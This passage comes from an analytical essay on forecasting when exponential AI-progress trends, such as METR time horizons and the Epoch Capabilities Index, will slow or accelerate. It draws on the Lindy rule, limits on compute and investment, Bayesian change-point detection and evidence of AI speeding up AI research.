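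The replies support part of the argument. Gott defends the scale-free prior by arguing that a process may well have a characteristic time scale, but the forecaster doesn't know it. Caves agrees that the rule is the best available when nobody can identify any time scale. *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton, 2005) criticises details of Gott's argument but defends its main insight, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer. Alexander's essay makes the same point with a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should not expect an eruption in the next hour.

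AI forecasters know the age of their trend, so Caves's objection applies to them. They may not be looking at a random moment either. Gott wouldn't use his formula at a wedding, because guests are there specifically to see the marriage begin. AI forecasters may instead be more likely to look near the end of their trend. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that interest in the subject grows as the technology advances. If the number of people asking about the trend doubles every year until it ends, about half of all those who ever ask will do so in its last year. This argument forecasts no better than Gott's original one, since it also ignores what people know about the date, but it shows that the estimate depends heavily on what "random" means.

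### Applying the rule to time or to level

Applied to time, the rule gives a seven-year-old trend an even chance of lasting at least seven more years. At one doubling every seven months, that is twelve doublings, or growth of about 4,000-fold. The same reasoning can apply to the height of the curve, with very different results. If the present level is a random fraction of the ceiling, the median ceiling is twice the present level, and the chance of growing at least another 4,000-fold is one in 4,000, or 0.025%. A forecaster who claims to know nothing can therefore defend either probability for the same growth.

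Sandberg and colleagues give a reason to prefer the version based on time. An S-shaped curve is close to zero or its ceiling most of the time, so a random moment is unlikely to fall near the middle of its height. A logistic curve that starts at a millionth of its ceiling takes about 20 doubling times to reach the inflection point, but only about three to climb from a quarter of the ceiling to three-quarters. Sandberg and colleagues accept that Gott's argument can apply to the date of the inflection point if the starting date is known, but they urge caution and refer readers to Caves.

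### Who has to justify the forecast

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of AI progress or explain why the Lindy rule isn't the right default. This is a fair demand to make of someone whose only argument is that every exponential ends, since that argument can't be used to estimate when the trend will bend.

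But the second requirement is easier to meet than the essay suggests. A sceptic can count the trend's age from 2024, which raises the two-year figure to 50%, or argue that the hazard rises as the trend uses up resources, which raises it to 40%. Neither argument requires a detailed model. A company that would go bankrupt if growth slowed before 2028 could not reasonably ignore even the original 22%.

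For distant thresholds, the rule also shifts the burden of proof to those who expect the trend to continue. If the trend would need longer than its present age to reach a level, it will probably bend first. This applies to levels more than about 4,000 times the present one if the trend began in 2019 and doubles every seven months, or about 100 times if it began in 2024 and doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure. For GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon is about 40 hours, a hundredfold increase would mean tasks that take a person two years. A horizon of one working month is much closer, and the chance that the trend bends before reaching it is 15% on the first set of assumptions and 24% on the second. Even if the trend bends first, later growth might still carry the horizon past a month. The rule therefore supports Alexander's argument strongly for levels a few doublings away but hardly at all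 for very remote ones.

### When knowledge should replace the rule

Gott himself showed how much other information can narrow the range. Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days when the 1993 paper appeared, and the formula gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents narrowed it to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the election calendar, the two-term limit and the historical rates of death, resignation and re-election gave 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton served another 2,795.

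Partial knowledge can modify the Lindy rule without replacing it. Caves considers the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. The Lindy rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years. If journals instead face a constant hazard of one in 60 per year, which sets a time scale of roughly one human lifetime, the chance is 13%. Caves also tries an intermediate model, in which the hazard falls with age but still depends on the 60-year time scale, and gets 31%. He stresses that including the time scale matters more than which model is used.

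Forecasters of an exponential trend always have at least one such piece of knowledge, which is that the growth can't continue indefinitely. The Lindy rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 7% chance of lasting another 93 years. At one doubling every seven months, that would multiply the quantity by about 10^48, an absurd result for anything that uses energy or materials. If the forecaster is certain only that the bend will come within 30 years, the median remaining life falls from seven years to 4.8 and the chance of a bend within two years rises from 22% to 27%. An earlier cut-off would have a larger effect.

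Specific news about a process can outweigh its age. By December 2025, yearly solar additions had risen for about 25 years, so the Lindy rule would have given them only about a 4% chance of falling in 2026. BloombergNEF's knowledge of China's policy changes was a much better guide.

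## Finding the limits by tracing what the growth depends on

BloombergNEF foresaw the fall in solar additions by tracking what those additions depended on. Forecasters can do the same for other exponential trends. They list the inputs the trend needs, then find how fast each one is growing and the nearest limit on it. From this they work out when each input will reach its limit and estimate how much that will slow the output.

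The date is the easier part. An input that stands at x, grows by a factor g each year and has a ceiling C reaches the ceiling after

t = ln(C/x)/ln g

years. A tenfold error in C moves the date by 2.1 years if the input triples every year, and by 4.3 years if it grows by 70%.

To estimate the slowdown, the forecaster needs the output's elasticity with respect to each input, which is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The output's growth rate is the sum of the inputs' growth rates, each multiplied by its elasticity. Suppose two inputs grow equally fast and have elasticities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the second stops growing, the output's growth rate falls by 30%. This calculation assumes that more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If every unit of output requires fixed amounts of both, the output stops growing when either input does.

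### Chips, money and electric power

AI developers need chips, money, electricity, researchers and data. Chips are the easiest to count. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, it had grown roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

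Better chips account for only a small part of this growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so buyers must spend about 1.9 times as much each year to get 2.5 times the computing power. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending at five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) passed $400 billion in 2025, up from roughly $97 billion in 2020. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, more than the companies' combined operating cash flow. They can keep building by borrowing, leasing data centres or bringing in outside investors, but further growth then depends on whether others are willing to take the risk.

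Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a US buildout of 183 gigawatts (GW) by 2032, together with work on later projects, would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification or highway booms took. Yet even a buildout this large implies that spending growth would slow. If the five companies' spending grew by 70% a year from its 2026 level, it would total $10.3 trillion by early 2030. The comparison is loose, because the companies also build abroad and for purposes other than AI.

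A forecast of data-centre power implies a forecast of spending. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 GW of data centres in 2027, about as much as it had built in total up to 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner expects about half that. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells the data behind the forecast, but they cite more than 24 GW already in an advanced stage of construction at 40 sites. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion per gigawatt, 50 GW would cost about $2 trillion, twice the yearly rate of AI investment that Epoch AI expected for 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips may replace power and buildings as the main shortage in 2027 or 2028.

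The leading developers can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold in each of the previous two years, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total's growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year. The table applies the formula to these figures.

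| Input | Starting point | Growth per year | Ceiling | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's electric power | 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 | 3-fold | 183 GW, the whole US buildout to 2032 | Early 2030 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of AI computing power | 20% at the end of 2025 | 1.5-fold | 100% | Late 2029 |
| World spending on AI infrastructure | About 1% of gross world product in 2026 | 1.7-fold | 5% of gross world product | About 2029 |
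| World spending on AI infrastructure | About 1% of gross world product in 2026 | 1.7-fold | All of gross world product | About 2035 |

The 5% ceiling is only an assumption, and the other three are far higher than any developer could reach. No developer will get every chip in the world or every new gigawatt in the United States, so growth should slow before these dates. OpenAI already expects slower growth, forecasting power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Reaching 12 GW would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

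Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) made a fuller calculation of this kind and concluded that the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, with electric power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. The buildout has stayed fairly close to that path. OpenAI's total computing power grew fourfold a year, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The projection for training runs themselves is harder to check because little public data exists on the leading companies' models after early 2025. The 2024 study left open whether companies would be willing to pay for such growth, and money now looks at least as pressing a limit as power.

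### Researchers and data

Human research labour grows more slowly than any of these inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites Epoch AI data showing that OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. But AI now does part of the work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That can't last long, because if the agents used 1% of the company's computing power today, at that rate they would need all of it within seven months.

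The supply of AI labour depends on inference, which means running trained models. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for running agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, so chip sales understate how fast the supply of AI labour can grow. Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes. If it is roughly right, companies will have to choose between using agents for their own research and selling them to customers.

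Data is the input whose limit is hardest to estimate. The stock of human writing is finite, but where a computer can check the answers, developers can have a model attempt problems and train it on the results, so more computing power can partly make up for a shortage of text. The limit also depends on current training methods, since people learn from far less text than language models do.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) uses the human brain to estimate what is sufficient for human-level ability. A brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 in its first 30 years, and the largest training runs passed that total around 2023. For most tasks, developers can also match the amount of data a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find one is equally likely to be any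 order of magnitude between the total used so far and 10^45 operations, an upper bound on evolution's search. A thousandfold increase in total computation by 2030 would cover about a fifth of that range, giving a 20% chance of success, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. Erdil thinks the real chance is significantly higher than 10%, since developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The upper bound is so far above current totals that the result depends mostly on giving each order of magnitude equal odds, an assumption much like the scale-free prior behind the Lindy rule.

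### How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A). Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power of their own (E):

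dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β represents how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve, and λ represents how much progress rises with more experiments. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and the model moves towards that state within months. If computing power for training and for experiments both grow at rate g, then

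growth rate of the horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)g

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon and doubles its doubling time.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The plot of horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Its slope gives γ = 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

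They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows after about 2028. In this scenario, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years late. More distant milestones are delayed longer. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 comes one year late, and one due in 2033 comes five years late. If γ falls as models grow, as the flattening suggests, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

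However, AI has already reached a one-week horizon, with GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours in 2026. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5 would not have reached that level until early 2028, even with no slowdown. A one-month horizon is two more doublings away, or about seven months at METR's latest pace. If that pace holds, models will pass it before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, and the four-year delay will not occur. Whitfill and colleagues offered the scenario mainly as an illustration. Its initial growth rate was too low, but their rule for what happens when growth in computing power slows is still untested.

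The rule can also help to show how severe a bend might be. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic run out of other users' chips to take over, and growth in their computing power slows from fourfold a year to the world's 2.6-fold. The horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.2. If world spending then stopped growing, companies would still buy new chips each year, and total computing power would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. Its growth would approach 1.3-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve. At that rate the horizon would double every 19 months, which would be a severe slowdown but still exponential growth. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" if growth in the leading developers' computing power slows around 2029.

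In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. In this version, halving the growth of computing power slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because the number of researchers keeps rising.

### Why slower chip growth did not slow the models

After 2023, the doubling time of horizons fell from about seven months to 3.6 months. If horizons simply followed world chip sales, it should have roughly doubled, because sixfold growth is about twice as fast as 2.5-fold growth on a logarithmic scale.

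Part of the explanation is that the sales figure counts only new chips and combines all buyers. Developers kept using chips sold during the 2023 surge to train later models. The leading companies also kept up fourfold growth by increasing their share of the total. Developers therefore felt much less of a slowdown than the sales figures suggest.

But this explains only why progress didn't slow, not why it sped up. A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. If γ is 0.45, that requires about 160 times as much effective compute each year. If computing power grows fourfold a year, algorithms must improve 40-fold. From the older data, Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37. Either algorithms have recently improved much faster, or γ has risen, so the same increase in effective compute now lengthens horizons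 more. Reasoning could have raised γ if it helps most on long tasks. Changes in METR's tasks may also explain some of the difference.

### Stacked S-curves

When one method of improvement flattens, a new one can keep the trend going. Besides fitting curves to METR's data, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about this process. Their simplified model multiplies k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time:

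f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time, and α is the gap between inflection points, which must be at least 2. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds on f in three phases. Before time zero, f grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection point, it stays between one quarter and 1. In between, it roughly follows

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

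Ge and colleagues describe this middle phase as "squared exponential growth", which sounds like acceleration. The formula is in fact the rising half of a bell curve, and on a logarithmic axis its slope falls steadily. The exact growth rate, found by taking the logarithm of f and differentiating, is

[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each bracket starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as its curve passes its inflection point, so the total starts near k and drops by about 1 at each inflection. With three widely spaced components, the doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to 10.5 months after the first inflection and 21 months after the second. Growth would stop soon after the third. Ge and colleagues note that growth slows throughout the middle phase.

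The doubling time in this formula can only lengthen, because all the components grow at full speed from the start, including those that nobody has invented yet. The formula therefore can't describe a period in which METR's doubling times shortened. A more realistic component has no effect until someone invents it, then multiplies the output by some factor M, and then flattens. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data treats reasoning this way. If such a component arrives every T years, the long-run growth rate is (ln M)/T, and the combined curve can look like one exponential even though every component flattens.

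A forecaster can then estimate how much innovation a trend requires. If each new component makes the time horizon ten times as long, a seven-month doubling time requires a new one about every 23 months, and a 3.6-month doubling time requires one every year. If older sources of progress have continued at their former pace, newer ones must now be multiplying the time horizon by about three each year. Reasoning, more reinforcement learning and better tools for agents are plausible candidates, but the gains from each will probably flatten in turn. To judge whether others will follow, the forecaster can ask which methods already work on a small scale and how much further developers could extend them.

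### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that does AI research could make all the other components arrive sooner, which would bend the trend upward before any limit bends it down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages: a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index means more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort raises the score further. The main question is whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of chips stays fixed.

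In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that experiments are the only input to better algorithms. The version that includes researchers allows a rough test, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour has a weight of 0.67 in research effort and λ/β is 0.95. Suppose AI does all the research, and effective labour grows in proportion to A^s. With fixed computing power, the growth rate of A rises over time only if 0.67 × 0.95 × s is greater than 1, so s must exceed 1.57. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must then roughly triple the effective research labour.

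Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI workers of a given ability. Reaching a factor of three also requires the workers to become better at research, which seems possible but far from certain. The estimates behind the threshold come from a time when people did nearly all the work.

METR's November report led Davidson to consider the first stage much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the index had brought a large increase in research labour. Davidson also slightly raised the estimate for the third stage, since some recent progress seems to have happened just because improvements were easier to find, as with reinforcement learning.

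The main objection concerns the second stage, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, which need chips. Some economists argue that research can go no faster than its scarcest input allows. If so, extra AI labour should have made little difference, because the growth of computing power has not accelerated. Davidson replies that AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, which rules out the strongest form of this view. That figure relies on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which includes a guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

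A milder bottleneck could still appear later. Suppose experiments take up a quarter of research time and AI can't shorten them. AI could then make research at most four times as fast, so a twofold speed-up would be well within the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a related problem. Some algorithms bring little benefit until training runs are very large, so a company without more chips could not use them. Davidson concludes that this would probably slow the feedback loop only slightly, but the conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress.

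Davidson thinks, based on the evidence as a whole, that sustained acceleration "could go either way", but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster in any case. On a logarithmic axis, a one-time speed-up like this would make the straight line steeper, while sustained acceleration would bend the line upward until it met a limit.

Google DeepMind has given apparently conflicting accounts of how AI has affected its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement,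 in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also linked self-improvement to a faster launch schedule.

Both accounts may be accurate. AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress only keeps its former pace, because the remaining problems are harder. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. The index is the better evidence because it measures a rate of progress, but it covers only one company. Elsewhere, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, five points above the previous record and above the existing trend for reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is just one data point.

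### Why a limit usually gives a latest date

If a forecaster has the right ceiling and growth rate for an input, the date when the input would reach that ceiling is the latest its growth can bend. That date is seldom the best estimate of when output growth will bend. Output growth may bend earlier because another input runs short, investors lose confidence, or a government intervenes. Output may also keep growing after the input slows, as chip performance did when manufacturers turned to multiple processors after clock speeds stalled. A limit gives a good central estimate only if it is close, rigid and hard to work around.

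The most certain ceilings tend to give the latest dates. Spending on AI can't exceed gross world product, which it would reach around 2035 at its present growth rate. A ceiling of 5% of gross world product gives a date around 2029, but nobody knows whether investors would stop there.

Even a distant cut-off can change a forecast considerably. Suppose AI progress depends on growing investment and must therefore bend within nine years. The Lindy rule then gives a seven-year-old trend a median of 2.7 more years instead of seven, and the chance of a bend within two years rises from 22% to 40%. The cut-off could be wrong, though, if algorithms improve quickly enough to make growing investment unnecessary, or if AI accelerates economic growth so much that investment can keep growing for longer.

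## Combining the evidence and updating it

A company deciding whether to prepare for a threshold needs one set of probabilities for when the quantity will cross it. To calculate them, a forecaster needs the present growth rate, a prior on the date of the bend and a range of growth rates after it. Each possible bend gives a crossing date, which the forecaster weights by the probability of that bend.

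### A worked example

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months, close to METR's latest figure for time horizons, and the threshold is 64 times its present level. If the quantity is a time horizon that starts at 40 hours, the threshold is about 15 working months. The threshold is six doublings away, so without a bend the quantity crosses it at month 24.

Now suppose a bend at month B lengthens the doubling time to 12 months. The quantity has doubled B/4 times by then, and each of the remaining 6 − B/4 doublings takes a year. The crossing comes at month

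B + 12(6 − B/4) = 72 − 2B

Each month earlier the trend bends, the crossing comes two months later. The crossing comes after month 36 if the trend bends before month 18, and after month 48 if it bends before month 12. Under the Lindy rule, a trend that has lasted *a* months has a *B*/(*a* + *B*) chance of bending before month *B*, so the chance of crossing after month 36 is 18/(*a* + 18), and the chance of crossing after month 48 is 12/(*a* + 12).

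| Crossing later than | Bend must come before | Chance if the trend is seven years old | Chance if it is two years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | Month 24 | 22% | 50% |
| Month 36 | Month 18 | 18% | 43% |
| Month 48 | Month 12 | 12.5% | 33% |
| Month 60 | Month 6 | 7% | 20% |

Month 24 is both the most likely crossing date and the median, whichever age the forecaster uses for the trend. But the average crossing date is about month 30 for the older trend and month 39 for the younger one, because a bend can only delay the crossing. A planner told only "24 months" would not know that there is between a one-in-eight and a one-in-three chance of waiting at least twice as long.

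A forecaster who has found a limit can cut off the prior at that limit and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. If the seven-year-old trend must bend within nine years, the chance of crossing later than month 36 rises from 18% to 31%, and later than month 48 from 12.5% to 22%.

The growth rate after the bend is also uncertain. The next table gives the chances for a seven-year-old trend, then for a two-year-old trend.

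| Doubling time after the bend | Later than month 36 | Later than month 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 12.5% / 33% | 0% / 0% |
| 12 months | 18% / 43% | 12.5% / 33% |
| 24 months | 20% / 47% | 19% / 44% |
| Growth stops | 22% / 50% | 22% / 50% |
| All four equally likely | 18% / 43% | 13% / 32% |

Averaging over the four possibilities gives almost the same answer as assuming 12 months, but it adds a chance that the quantity never reaches the threshold. That chance is about 6% for the older trend and 12.5% for the younger.

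Uncertainty about the current growth rate mostly affects the chance of an early crossing. If the current doubling time is equally likely to be three, four or six months, the older trend's chance of crossing by month 24 falls from 78% to 54%, while its chance of crossing after month 36 rises only from 18% to 20%.

Forecasters who can't decide between two priors should average the resulting probabilities, not the inputs. Averaging the probabilities from the two ages gives a 30% chance of crossing later than month 36. Using the average age of four and a half years would give 25%, because the chance of an early bend rises faster and faster as the assumed age falls.

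With more inputs, it is easier to simulate. The forecaster draws a value for each input, calculates the crossing date, and repeats this thousands of times. The draws should not always be independent, because a quantity that grows faster reaches a fixed limit sooner.

### Adding an upward bend

If the next change instead shortens the doubling time to two months and comes at month B, the crossing will come at month 12 + B/2, between months 12 and 24.

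How far this moves the forecast depends on what the prior covers. If the Lindy figures refer to the next change in either direction, and each direction is equally likely, the chances of a late crossing halve. For the two-year-old trend, the chance of crossing later than month 36 falls from 43% to 21%, and the chance of crossing before month 18 is now 17%. If the figures refer only to downward bends, and upward bends have a separate and equal risk, the chance of a late crossing falls less, from 43% to 34% for the two-year-old trend and from 18% to 16% for the seven-year-old trend. Both versions count only the first change, although a trend that speeds up may still slow down before the crossing.

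Many disputes about AI progress depend on whether a speedup is a one-off jump or a lasting change in slope. If the quantity jumps fourfold and then grows at its old rate, it crosses the threshold eight months sooner, however far away the threshold is. A lasting doubling of the growth rate halves all of the remaining time. In 2025 a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that METR's recent acceleration might be a one-off jump, because developers were quickly scaling up reinforcement learning to match pretraining. Once they had caught up, the commenter argued, the long-term trend would have been brought forward by less than a year in total.

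### How long a bend takes to show

Time without a bend is also evidence. In the worked example, if the trend has not bent after a year, the chance of crossing later than month 36 falls from 18% to 6% for the older trend and from 43% to 14% for the younger. The forecaster can make this update only if they know that the trend has not bent, which is harder to determine than it seems.

Suppose one measurement is good to within a factor of two, or one doubling. If growth halves, the quantity falls behind its old path by half a doubling for every old doubling time that passes. A single point therefore needs about two old doubling times to stand out, or eight months in the example. In general the delay is

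d × e/|1 − r|

where d is the old doubling time, e is the error in doublings and r is the new growth rate as a fraction of the old one. A complete stop would stand out after four months, and the bend in the example, which cuts growth to a third, after six. A 20% slowdown would take 20 months, by which time the threshold is nearly in reach. A doubling of the growth rate stands out after four months, so of two changes by the same factor, the speed-up is easier to see.

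Several measurements can reveal a slowdown sooner. If readings are monthly, their errors are independent and the old trend is well known, a halving of growth would show after about six months instead of eight. Errors that all the points share, like the one ErnestScribbler tested for time horizons, don't hide a change of slope.

It can take a long time to confirm that a trend has changed. METR's original 2025 paper mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, but only six data points supported it, and *METR Time Horizons* says the hint was "pretty speculative" until a later update confirmed it.

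### Bayesian change-point detection

Two straight lines always fit a record at least as well as one. A participant in the discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection after another took a better fit as a sign that the change was real. Bayesian change-point detection addresses the problem by comparing how probable the data are with and without a bend. The forecaster calculates the probability of the data for a bend at every possible date and for every plausible new slope, then averages these probabilities using the prior. Dividing the average by the probability of the data with no bend gives the Bayes factor. Allowing many dates and slopes spreads the probability over many possible records, so the Bayes factor favors a bend only if the actual record is much more probable under some of those dates and slopes than with no bend.

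Suppose that in the worked example, the reading at month 8 is one doubling below the old trend. Errors stay within a factor of two 95% of the time, so a miss this large is unusual if growth has not changed. If growth halved at some point in those eight months, the reading is on average between four and five times as probable as it would be under the old trend. But a seven-year-old trend had only a 9% chance of bending in that time, so the chance that it has bent is now about 30%. For a two-year-old trend, which started with a 25% chance, it is about 60%. The forecaster should give the slower path that much weight and keep the rest on the old one.

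Redrawing the line after every new point does much worse. With readings two months apart and errors of this size, the newer reading will be lower than the older one about a quarter of the time, even if the quantity keeps doubling every four months. A forecaster who announces a bend whenever a result falls outside the 95% range has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 results.

In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success as strong evidence against a superexponential trend, one whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The reader was comparing it with the curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. One result could reasonably count against that particular curve, but it was weak evidence about whether growth would speed up. Growth did speed up over the next six months.

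### The 2024 break in the capabilities index

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies a simple version of change-point detection to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index behaves roughly like a logarithm, so steady progress makes a straight line on a linear axis. Epoch AI kept the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two lines that met at each one, and chose the date with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

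After a penalty for the extra parameters, the Bayes factor in favour of the break was 5.7. This raises a prior probability of 50% to 85%, and one of 20% to 59%. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

That second range ends before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared in September 2024, even though reasoning models are the usual explanation for the break. The early date may result from fitting two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused a jump, the steeper line would have to start before it to reach the later points.

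A follow-up study by Epoch AI in April 2026 allowed for jumps. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to early data and measuring how well it predicted later results. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, the best description was one line for ordinary models and a higher line, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

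The index doesn't use human completion times, so the uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks can't have caused its break. There is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but it is less clear whether the change was mostly a jump or mostly a steeper slope, and whether it affected the whole industry.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the record by company and concluded that the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI's models overtook the others and were the frontier for a while, so the industry's trend took on OpenAI's slope. Anthropic's models had no such break until late 2025, when their slope, like OpenAI's in 2024, suddenly rose to about twice its earlier value.

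METR explains the later break differently in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

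The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

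Public scores also show how much a single model can change the measured pace of improvement. The record on the Epoch index was 154 in November 2025. At the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, it would have reached between 169 and 170 a year later. The record was 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. With that score, the industry improved about 1.3 times as fast as before over the year, instead of keeping to its earlier pace.

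METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

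Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much labour would have to speed up for the guess to be right. Research improves only the algorithms, while computing power grows at its own pace, so algorithmic progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If algorithmic progress depends about equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to this estimate. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the required speed-up would be much lower if the real acceleration were 1.4 times.

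nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the break at all. If large-scale reasoning training sped up progress in 2024 and AI assistance then sped it up again, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as at first. Instead, two companies each had one twofold speed-up at different times, which is what would happen if Anthropic had simply adopted the same training method later.

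An industry total can accelerate even if no company does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic's share of it grew.

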